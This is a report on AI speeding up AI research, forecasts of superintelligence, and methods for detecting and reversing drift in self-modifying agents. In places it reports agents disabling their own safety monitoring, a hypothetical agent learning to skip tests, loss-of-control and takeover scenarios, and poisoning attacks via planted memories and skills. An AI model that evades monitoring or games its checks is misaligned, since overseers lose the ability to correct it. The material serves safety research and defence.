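Biologists can test whether an evolutionary outcome was inevitable by restarting a population from frozen bacteria. In Lenski's experiment, the bacteria that couldn't use citrate died out after living alongside the citrate eaters for more than 10,000 generations. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, restarted the population from earlier samples. The bacteria that couldn't use citrate survived in every replay, so their extinction had not been inevitable.

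In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on the training of neural networks. They made two copies of a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but later it was not. Networks already trained on another task were far more stable than new ones, although longer pre-training made language models less stable in some cases. The result of retraining a finished model may therefore depend less on chance than that of training one from scratch, but the researchers didn't test how safely the copies behaved.

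The full experiment has only been proposed for agents that change their own memory or code. Ye and colleagues started all their runs from the beginning, so they couldn't separate early luck from later luck. The tools now exist. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that can save the state of an agent's files, running programs and the outside services it has changed, then start separate branches from that point. When the system rolls an agent back, the agent keeps its knowledge of failed attempts. This helps the agent recover from mistakes, but the experiment would need every copy to start with the same memory.

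Researchers would also need to check that the saved version is faithful. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends comparing a restored copy with the original run as it continues. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) found that a replay can differ from the original even with the same seeds, because the chips don't always produce identical output. For measuring chance, though, the restored copies only need to behave like the original on average.

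Rare outcomes would remain hard to measure. If none of 20 copies became unsafe, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk per copy was below about 14%. Twenty runs as expensive as the Darwin Gödel Machine's would cost about $440,000, so it would be cheaper to start with agents that only write notes.

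## What futures do forecasters describe, and what do measurements show so far?

Forecasts of the larger loop, in which AI systems help to build their successors, range from a plateau to superintelligence within a year or two. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic describes three possible futures:

- Progress stalls. Bigger training runs bring smaller gains, or chips and electricity run short. Existing models still spread through the economy.
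- AI does most of the development work, while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Efficiency gains compound.
- AI designs and trains its own successors. Computing power sets the pace, and people mostly check the work.

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks the evidence points towards the future in which people still direct the research.

These futures differ mainly in whether they assume AI will acquire research judgement, the ability to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. If it doesn't, people will limit the pace of research, though by Thorstad's arithmetic it could still go 20 times as fast if they had only 5% of the work left to do. Anthropic has already reached such a limit, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

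Anthropic is least certain about safety in the future where AI builds its own successors. Models might find ways people have missed to keep their successors safe. Or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might become more common and harder to understand with each generation.

*From AGI to ASI*, also from June 2026, describes four routes by which human-level AI might become superintelligent, which Genewein and colleagues take to mean more capable than a large organisation of people. The routes are more computing power, a new kind of AI, large groups of agents working together, and recursive improvement. Several could operate at once, so progress could continue on the others even if one stalled.

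Even a stall could bring large changes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms will cut the computing cost of any fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes much faster progress, month by month, at a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI assistants make its algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026, three times as fast by January 2027 and about 50 times as fast by September 2027. Superintelligence follows within months. In one ending the company races ahead and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down and people keep control. The pace depends on the assumptions that AI takes over research judgement as well as coding and that a shortage of chips for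 experiments doesn't slow progress much.

### Many copies that slowly grow apart

One of OpenBrain's models never finishes training. The company updates the model's weights every day, using data the previous day's version produced. But every copy has the same weights, so there is only one new version to test each day.

Agents that keep their own notes and skills are harder to test. Suppose a company releases a tested agent to 10,000 customers, and each copy writes 20 notes a day. Together the copies write 200,000 notes a day, in response to different jobs and feedback. After a month each copy has written 600 notes, and the results of the release test no longer exactly describe any of the copies.

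The average refusal rate could hide the problem. Suppose every copy refused 99% of harmful requests at release, and one copy in a hundred has since fallen to 50%. The average is still 98.5%, yet 100 customers have an agent that carries out half the harmful requests it gets. If the company retested 20 copies at random, it would have an 82% chance of missing all the bad ones.

The three accounts give this future less attention, and it doesn't require AI research to speed up. A stall could make it worse, since each copy would go longer before a new model replaced it. Fast progress wouldn't necessarily prevent it either. If customers keep an agent's notes when they upgrade, the new model starts work with habits that the older one wrote down. Menon and colleagues found that several models continued the drift of a weaker model when they took over its work.

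Companies and outside evaluators mostly measure new models, so their figures provide little evidence of how far the copies in use have diverged, but more about the company loop.

### How much has Anthropic sped up?

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

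Anthropic gives each model a combined score on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main calculation compares how fast this score rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it has risen since. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the unreleased models were useful here because METR could date them by when most Anthropic staff got access and put them on the same timeline as the public ones.

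METR found that Anthropic's progress, as measured by the score, was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent slope on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year earlier.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index itself adds uncertainty because it has no natural unit. If this year's models solve ten tasks that last year's couldn't, how many points they gain depends on how much harder those tasks are than the ones earlier models solved, and nobody can measure that directly. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

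The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the estimate of 1.9 would be too high.

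A single large jump can also look like a change of slope. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was much stronger than the models before it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards. The later slope was still 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one, which is consistent with METR's view that the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone.

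Most of METR's team settled on an overall figure of about 2, partly because of non-public evidence. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

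If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, because the pace would have risen to 1.2 times the old one without AI's extra help. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4 and the same share, AI made progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

METR also found that AI could not yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. So far, most of the effect seems to come from AI helping people.

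#### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still say where its conclusions rested on removed material, and it listed the missing topics, which include estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow Anthropic down.

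Those details are important for predicting whether the speed-up will continue. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this finding.

The public figures don't show whether the gains are compounding, either. If better models keep speeding up research, the trend line should keep getting steeper, whereas a single bend means that progress sped up once. It is hard to tell which has happened from a year of noisy scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, therefore fits several shapes to the same data, including a straight line, a line with a break and an exponential curve.

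In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment. The difference between that forecast and a steady doubled pace depends entirely on the next few points on the graph.

### Faster work and faster progress

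Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls during METR's visit, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. In an earlier survey of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

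Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a fourfold productivity gain is very unlikely, if that means AI is as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Part of the difference is that people use AI for work they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

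Counting code has the same problem. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that a researcher's total output therefore more than doubled, if each line is as good as before and standard economic models apply. Others at METR disagree. Even if research output doubles, models may not improve twice as fast, because extra experiments still have to wait for computers to run them.

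Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model, with the code still having to pass the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so a real training run would not speed up 52-fold. But the improvement between models is real, because every model got the same code and checks. Speeding up code is also the easiest kind of research to automate, because a timer gives the agent a clear score after every attempt.

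Anthropic's agents also did well on a more open-ended problem, finding ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The upper limit was the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap to that limit in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined time and about $18,000 of computing. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

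#### OpenAI's figures

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The effect on longer projects could be much larger than a doubling. If a project needs four such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently, an agent with no person to fix its mistakes would have finished 0.3% of projects in March and 4.5% in October, a 16-fold increase. It would still have failed at more than 95% of projects in October.

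*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), also on LessWrong, cites the same OpenAI post as evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 argues that if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a similar effect, because its models are not far behind.

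That challenge is fair, but a flat number of experiments may have another explanation. If OpenAI's researchers already use all the chips they have, AI can't help them run more experiments, though it can help them choose and prepare better ones. They would then learn more from each experiment while the number stayed flat. OpenAI could test this by tracking how much each experiment improves its models.

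### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026) describes the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Each token in a text the model hasn't seen is scored as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these scores. For example, if a model gives the two tokens in a short text probabilities of 50% and 25%, the scores are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04.

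*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports this measure for OpenAI's 13 models since GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen by about 17% a year since.

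AI help could be one cause, but a more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after delays. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI solved its problems and then applied two years of delayed ideas and unused computing power, the loss would drop sharply even without AI help. The drop would slow once that backlog ran out, so the next few models should help decide between the two explanations.

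Two broader measures of capability, the Epoch index and an index called MCI, don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from a METR research note of December 5 that models may differ in how well they use many tokens of output. The loss measures one prediction at a time, while a benchmark usually lets a model reason at length before it answers. A model could therefore get much better at single predictions without improving as much at long reasoning.

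In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of the measure's weaknesses. The main weakness for a forecaster is that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve scientific problems and write working code. Pachocki thinks the later methods mostly draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, a steep fall in loss today could lead to large gains once those methods catch up. If Kaplan is right that loss misses much of what makes models capable, the same fall could mean much less. Under either view, the sevenfold change doesn't show that AI is progressing seven times as fast.

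### Can AI judge research?

The speed tests all give the agent a goal. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a good direction, using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. The team found 129 moments where a researcher had gone off course for a while, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

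The team deliberately drew these comparisons from moments when the researcher chose badly. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of them, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time on bad moments and 20% on good ones would win about 42% overall.

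*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), gives a less favourable result. A model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and the researchers compare its choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, while the estimate for people was 77%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

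| | Anthropic's next-step test | *TASTE* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | What to do next in an investigation | Which of two proposals is better |
| What it can see | The work so far, including results | The proposals, before anyone has done the work |
| Which cases | Moments when a researcher went off course | Pairs of safety proposals |
| Who decides what is right | A copy of Claude that knows how the session ended | Human experts |
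| Best result | 64% in April 2026 | 60% in August 2026 |

These differences can explain most of the disagreement. A model halfway through an investigation can use error messages and early results, which aren't available for a proposal. Anthropic's test also compares the model with a person at a bad moment, whereas *TASTE* compares it with experts' considered opinions. Finally, a Claude judge may prefer another Claude model's reasoning, although the 20% result on strong moments shows that it doesn't always favor the model.

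Both tests are also small. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model in August was barely distinguishable from chance. The data suggest that the rapid gains in coding have not brought a similar gain in judging proposals, but they can't show whether newer models have become worse at it.

This is the strongest evidence for Salvaggio's doubt, from November 2026, that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of research. On this view, a company can automate more and more of the checkable work and still have to wait for people to do the rest. OpenAI's figures partly fit this view, since its agents did far better at watching training runs than at some harder engineering work.

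Part of Anthropic's reply is that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Discoveries like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This is the kind of work Claude does best. Salvaggio could therefore be right about judgement, and progress could still be very fast. The argument is stronger against forecasts in which AI does without people altogether.

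A better test would have models and researchers each choose from the same proposals, then run all the chosen experiments and compare the findings from each group's choices. This would take more work than asking for opinions, but it wouldn't rely on experts or another model to judge who was right.

### What forecasters expect, and how they have done

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, and it published the results in June. Respondents estimated when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

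The wording "every occupation" pushes the dates later, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the milestone. The assumption that the milestone will be reached this century pushes them earlier. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of reaching it this century and answers 2050 is putting the chance of reaching it by 2050 at 40%.

The question also differs from whether AI will automate AI research, which is one occupation. Forecasts for milestones closer to that one give much earlier dates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, after METR's assessment, the podcaster Dwarkesh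 Patel said he expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. These individuals were reacting to evidence that did not exist when the panel answered.

Someone could consistently expect AI to automate most AI research by 2028 but not to beat top professionals in every field until 2050. For both predictions to come true, automated research would have to run into limits soon after 2028, or other jobs would have to require things that research can't supply quickly.

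#### Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow

Several forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. One common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take humans. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier. By March 5, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)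 reports that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Forecasts of the research speed-up seem to have been too slow as well:

- *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast based on how fast time horizons were growing, expected AI to speed up companies' research by about two times in early 2028. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was close to that in October 2026, more than a year sooner.
- Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.
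- Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, expected AI to speed things up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

These forecasts look wrong mainly if METR's central estimate is right. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, and AI caused 80% of that speed-up, then AI alone sped up work by a factor of about 1.3, and Greenblatt's forecast was roughly correct.

Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The comparison is rough, because the story's figures cover only algorithms, while METR's cover everything that raises benchmark scores. If growing computing power supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and kept contributing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would have to triple for total progress to double. In the story, that tripling happens in January 2027. But some of the real speed-up came from hiring and other causes, and the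 most dramatic events in *AI 2027* come later, so its early accuracy is only modest support for its ending.

Older forecasts often expected progress too soon. In 1965, I. J. Good thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. The same year, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Both expected one trend to continue until machines reached that level. So although recent forecasters have been too cautious about progress one year ahead, their 25-year forecasts may not be too cautious.

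### Early signs to watch

As of December 2026, the evidence best fits the future in which AI does a growing share of the work while people direct it. That could be a stage on the way to AI building its own successors, so the most useful signs are those that would appear before AI takes over the whole research process. The fourth future, in which deployed copies of an AI become different from one another, could happen alongside any of the others.

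| Future | Early signs that would favour it | Where things stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Yearly gains on new, harder tests shrink even as companies spend more on computing | Anthropic's scores were rising faster than before |
| AI does the work and people direct it | Agents finish more of the tasks they get, but their choices between research ideas don't improve. Projects spend more of their time waiting for human review | OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate since March. Models were near chance on *TASTE*. Code review was slowing Anthropic down |
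| AI builds its own successors | Each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did, with no faster growth in chips or staff. Models choose better next steps than researchers even when the researchers choose well | METR saw only early signs of important work without human help. Models won about 20% of comparisons with strong human choices |
| Copies in use grow apart | Copies of the same release give increasingly different results on the same safety test. More failures trace back to notes or skills that a copy wrote for itself | *SEABench* had traced such failures in the laboratory. The company figures tracked new models, not copies in use |

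## How can changes in a self-modifying agent be tracked and reversed?

If copies of an agent become different as they are used, their developer needs to know what changed in each one and how to change it back. Suppose the calendar agent has written down a lesson telling it to skip the clock tests, and it now misses clock bugs. Someone has to trace the missed bugs to that lesson, remove it, and find out what else it has affected.

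### Recording where a change came from

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, by Chen and colleagues, covers 683 papers and proposes a framework called SAVER for following one change through an agent.

| Part of SAVER | What it identifies | The calendar agent's lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | The place that holds the change | The memory file |
| Adaptation | The operation that made or moved it | The agent turned one failure into a general rule |
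| Violation | The safety property that failed | Scope, because the rule covers far more than the failure behind it |
| Exposure | The event that reveals the problem | A user's meeting appears an hour late |
| Response | The way to contain or repair it | Remove the lesson and whatever the agent built on it |

The survey treats the first two parts as a unit because the harm a statement can do depends on where it appears. "The clock tests failed" is harmless in a job log. It can do damage once the agent turns it into a rule, and more if the agent builds that rule into a script that other agents use.

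Nobody can fill in such a table months later unless the scaffold kept an update record from the start. For this lesson, the record would include the job that prompted it, the conditions under which it held, the test it passed before being adopted (here, none) and the saved version to restore. Chen and colleagues would also record the options the agent considered but didn't choose, and the version of the approval test. If the agent considered setting the clock to London time but chose to skip the tests instead, its way of choosing lessons needs fixing as well as its memory. If the approval test has changed since, the score may have risen only because the test got easier.

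Logging also has to continue after the agent saves the lesson. Whenever the scaffold puts the lesson into the model's input, it should log the job and link any note or skill the agent saves from that job back to the lesson. The agent should not be able to edit these logs.

### Testing a change before the agent keeps it

Suppose an update gate sends harmful requests to the old and new versions of an agent, and rejects the update if refusals have clearly fallen. The two scores will differ a little by chance, so the gate needs enough prompts to tell a real fall from luck. To detect a fall in the refusal rate from p₁ to p₂, each version has to answer about

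n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. Here z_α depends on how often the gate may reject an update that changed nothing, and z_β on how reliably it must catch a real fall. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.64 and 0.84. A fall from 99% to 98% then takes about 1,800 prompts per version.

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject about ten of 200 harmless updates. To keep the chance of even one false alarm across all 200 at 5%, the developer could lower each test's rate to 0.025%, which raises z_α to 3.48 and the number of prompts to about 5,500. A developer who doesn't mind losing ten harmless updates may prefer the 5% test, which needs fewer prompts.

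| Fall in refusals | False alarms allowed | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 5% for each update | 1,800 |
| 99% to 98% | 5% in total over 200 updates | 5,500 |
| 99% to 98.9% | 5% for each update | 130,000 |
| 99% to 94% | 5% for each update | 160 |
| 99% to 94% | 5% in total over 200 updates | 500 |

Small falls are the main problem. Fifty falls of 0.1 percentage points each would take the agent from 99% to 94%, and the gate with 5,500 prompts would have a better than 90% chance of letting all fifty through. But comparing the latest version with the original would reveal the total fall with only a few hundred prompts.

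Regulators of medical software face the same problem. A series of updates, each approved as no worse than the last, can make a product steadily worse. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) credits Feng, Emerson and Simon with earlier work on this effect, which those three called "bio-creep".

An agent's developer should therefore compare each new version with both the original, to reveal slow drift, and the previous version, to help find the update responsible for a sudden fall. The developer needs to keep the original in working order to run it again whenever the test changes.

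Running both versions on the same prompts reduces the testing needed, because the gate can count only the prompts on which they differ. In the best case, where the new version fails on everything the old one failed on plus another 1% of prompts, about 700 prompts are enough instead of 1,800. A developer can also reduce testing by checking a day's 20 notes together. If the batch fails, the developer can find a single bad note in about five more rounds by repeatedly testing half of the notes still under suspicion.

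That search can fail if the harm comes from a combination of changes. Chen and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful capability across three skills, each of which looks acceptable alone. Checking every new skill together with those already installed cut the attacks' success rate from 69.0% to 22.5%, while the share of harmless workflows that passed fell only from 99.7% to 99.5%. The gate therefore has to test the whole updated agent.

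### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) rejects an update unless fresh evidence shows an improvement, whereas the gate described so far keeps an update unless the test shows harm.

It also limits mistakes over the agent's whole life. With an ordinary 5% gate, an agent could submit the same useless update 20 times and have a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. The SGM starts with a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and spends some of it on every attempt, including the failures. One way to divide the budget is to give attempt number k an allowance of

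α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

The first attempt gets an error allowance of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts the agent makes. The chance that the agent ever accepts an update that isn't an improvement is therefore at most 5%, even if earlier results influenced which updates it proposed.

Each attempt follows the same order:

1. The agent proposes a change and can try it out on practice data.
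2. The system freezes the new version, the old version and the scoring rule.
3. It sets aside the error allowance before anyone sees the results.
4. It tests both versions on fresh data and installs the new one only if the evidence is strong enough.

In one demonstration, the SGM evaluated updates to an image classifier. For each update, the old and new versions labelled the same 25,000 randomly drawn images. For the first update, only the new version was right on 3,941 images and only the old version was right on 954, so the SGM accepted it. The second update had looked 0.43 percentage points better on practice data, but on fresh images only the new version was right on 401 and only the old version was right on 405, and the SGM rejected it.

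A longer series of simulations, in which the task was to choose settings for a numerical calculation, gives a better idea of how much extra testing the SGM needs. A system that relied on a quick check of eight examples made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The SGM made none and ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% compared with 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A plain gate that allowed a 5% error on every attempt did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. On a stricter version of the task, even the quick check made no mistakes, so the extra testing had no benefit.

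These results support testing on fresh data more than they support a lifetime budget. The budget also makes good updates harder to accept. In another simulation, a modest but real improvement had a 29% chance of passing with an allowance of 5%, but less than a 5% chance with the smaller allowance for a tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from any one test is capped, a gate like this will eventually stop accepting updates. An agent that writes 20 notes a day would have to gather more and more evidence for each note, or the developer would have to start a new budget and give up the lifetime guarantee.

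The SGM's guarantee is also narrower than that of Schmidhuber's original machine. The proof in *Gödel Machines* had to account for any better rewrite the program might find if it kept searching, while the SGM compares two versions on one score. If that score measures coding, an update can pass even though the agent now refuses fewer harmful requests, so a developer would still need the separate comparison with the original version of the agent on those requests.

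Finally, the guarantee holds only if the agent can't alter the test, the test data or the record of the budget. This is a practical concern. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work.

### Limiting where a change applies

A change that passes the gate doesn't have to apply everywhere. Chen and colleagues argue that permission to store something should not determine what it may influence later. Under the range of permissions they suggest, an agent might use one note only as background, let another guide its plans, and act on a third only after a person confirms it.

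The calendar agent's lesson could have guided its plan only for the one program where the tests had failed, without allowing the agent to skip a test. The lesson could also have expired after a month. Either limit would have reduced the damage even if nobody had noticed that the lesson was wrong.

Such limits must still hold after the agent rewrites its notes. An agent that condenses a conversation may keep a claim but lose track of who made it, so a stranger's suggestion later looks like an instruction from the user. The survey describes an experiment in which each item in memory carried a label for the authority of its source. Across 350 pairs of tasks, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero. Success on authorised tasks stayed almost the same, at 40.0% compared with 39.7%.

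A scaffold can enforce labels like these regardless of how the model interprets them. This is an advantage over safety reminders in the prompt, which Liu and colleagues found give only superficial protection.

### Testing the same agent as it changes

Longitudinal evaluation means testing the same agent repeatedly as it changes, instead of once before release. Chen and colleagues propose a measure called boundary drift, which compares the agent's decisions on a fixed set of safety questions with those of the original version:

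BD_t = d(b(A₀), b(A_t))

Here b(A₀) is the original agent's list of decisions, b(A_t) is the list after t updates, and d measures how much the two lists differ. The simplest choice for d is the share of questions on which the two versions decide differently.

Boundary drift, the share of decisions that differ between two versions of an agent, can reveal changes that an average hides. Suppose the original refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, and so does the latest version. If both fail on the same ten requests, boundary drift is zero. If the old failures were all about mild insults and the new ones are all about malware, the refusal rate is still 99%, but boundary drift is 2%. The measure doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, so someone has to look at the 20 decisions that differ.

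Another proposed measure is the share of refusals, failures and corrections that the agent keeps or consults when it chooses what to learn. If it had 40 such experiences in a month and kept or consulted four, the share would be 10%. This share may predict drift, because Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful tasks largely prevented their agents from becoming less safe. But nobody has yet shown that either measure gives warning of real failures.

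A fixed set of questions can also miss a harmful note if none of the questions causes the scaffold to retrieve it. The lesson about clock tests, for example, has no effect on a job that doesn't involve clocks. The developer can use the retrieval log to find recent notes that the scaffold has never used during a test, then write tasks that would cause it to retrieve them.

The moment an agent saves something is a good time to test it. Chen and colleagues report a study in which 12 models received users' claims in one conversation and answered neutral questions in a later one. The models wrongly deferred to the earlier claims in 71.9% of cases when they had saved a claim to memory, and in 45.0% when they hadn't. The models chose what to save, so saving may not have caused the whole difference, but it did indicate which cases were riskier.

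### Removing a change and everything based on it

Suppose a monitor notices the calendar agent about to skip a clock test and stops it. The user is safe for now, but the note that led the agent to skip the test is still in its memory. The agent may also have written a skill called "quick test" that leaves out the clock tests, and another agent may have copied that skill. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between blocking one bad event, repairing the note that caused it, and repairing the note's "descendants", the later memories and skills the agent derived from it.

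Two studies they review show why the distinction matters. In one, attackers planted misleading records of past jobs, and the agent turned them into skills. A safety check caught 98.5% of the planted records but only 11.4% of the skills, and 80.0% of the attacks that worked through skills still worked after researchers deleted the records. In the other, researchers planted eight malicious skills in a collection. Coding agents that read them while writing their own skills produced another 31 to 64 with the same malicious pattern, depending on the model, and deleting the original eight would have left these new ones in place.

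The simplest remedy is a rollback, which returns the agent to an earlier saved version. If someone finds the bad lesson after two weeks, when the agent has done 280 more jobs and written a note after each, a rollback removes all 280 notes along with the lesson. A targeted repair keeps more of them. If the log shows the lesson in the model's input for 14 of those jobs, the developer can check the notes from those 14 jobs first, then any notes the agent wrote with one of those notes in its input.

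Targeted repair works only where a change can be traced to its source. When an agent merges ten notes into one summary, it may be impossible to tell which sentence came from which note. Changes to weights are even harder to trace, because training mixes the effects of thousands of examples in the same numbers. The usual remedy is to go back to a saved model and retrain it without the bad examples. Rolling back an agent cannot recall an email it has sent or fix a calendar program that customers have already installed.

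The order of work matters too. Chen and colleagues recommend isolating the suspect note and tracing its descendants before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the rest. Their full test of a repair has eight steps:

1. Start with a known piece of stored information.
2. Let the agent summarise it, share it or turn it into a skill.
3. Add unrelated tasks or a delay.
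4. Give the agent a task that should bring the information back.
5. Measure what the agent does.
6. Repair the note and its known descendants.
7. Test whether the old behaviour returns.
8. Let the agent learn from new tasks for a set number of updates, then test again.

The eighth step is included because the agent could relearn the same lesson. If the clock tests still fail because the London setting is missing, the calendar agent will have the same reason to skip them as before. A lasting repair would also correct the setting, or stop rewarding the agent for jobs that end with fewer tests.

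Hardly anyone has run the full sequence. The survey compares 12 groups of existing tests and finds that none directly tests rollback or checks that deleting a note removed all of its influence, though two groups cover rollback in part. Developers have much better evidence that they can stop a bad action than that they can remove its cause.

### What the tests can miss

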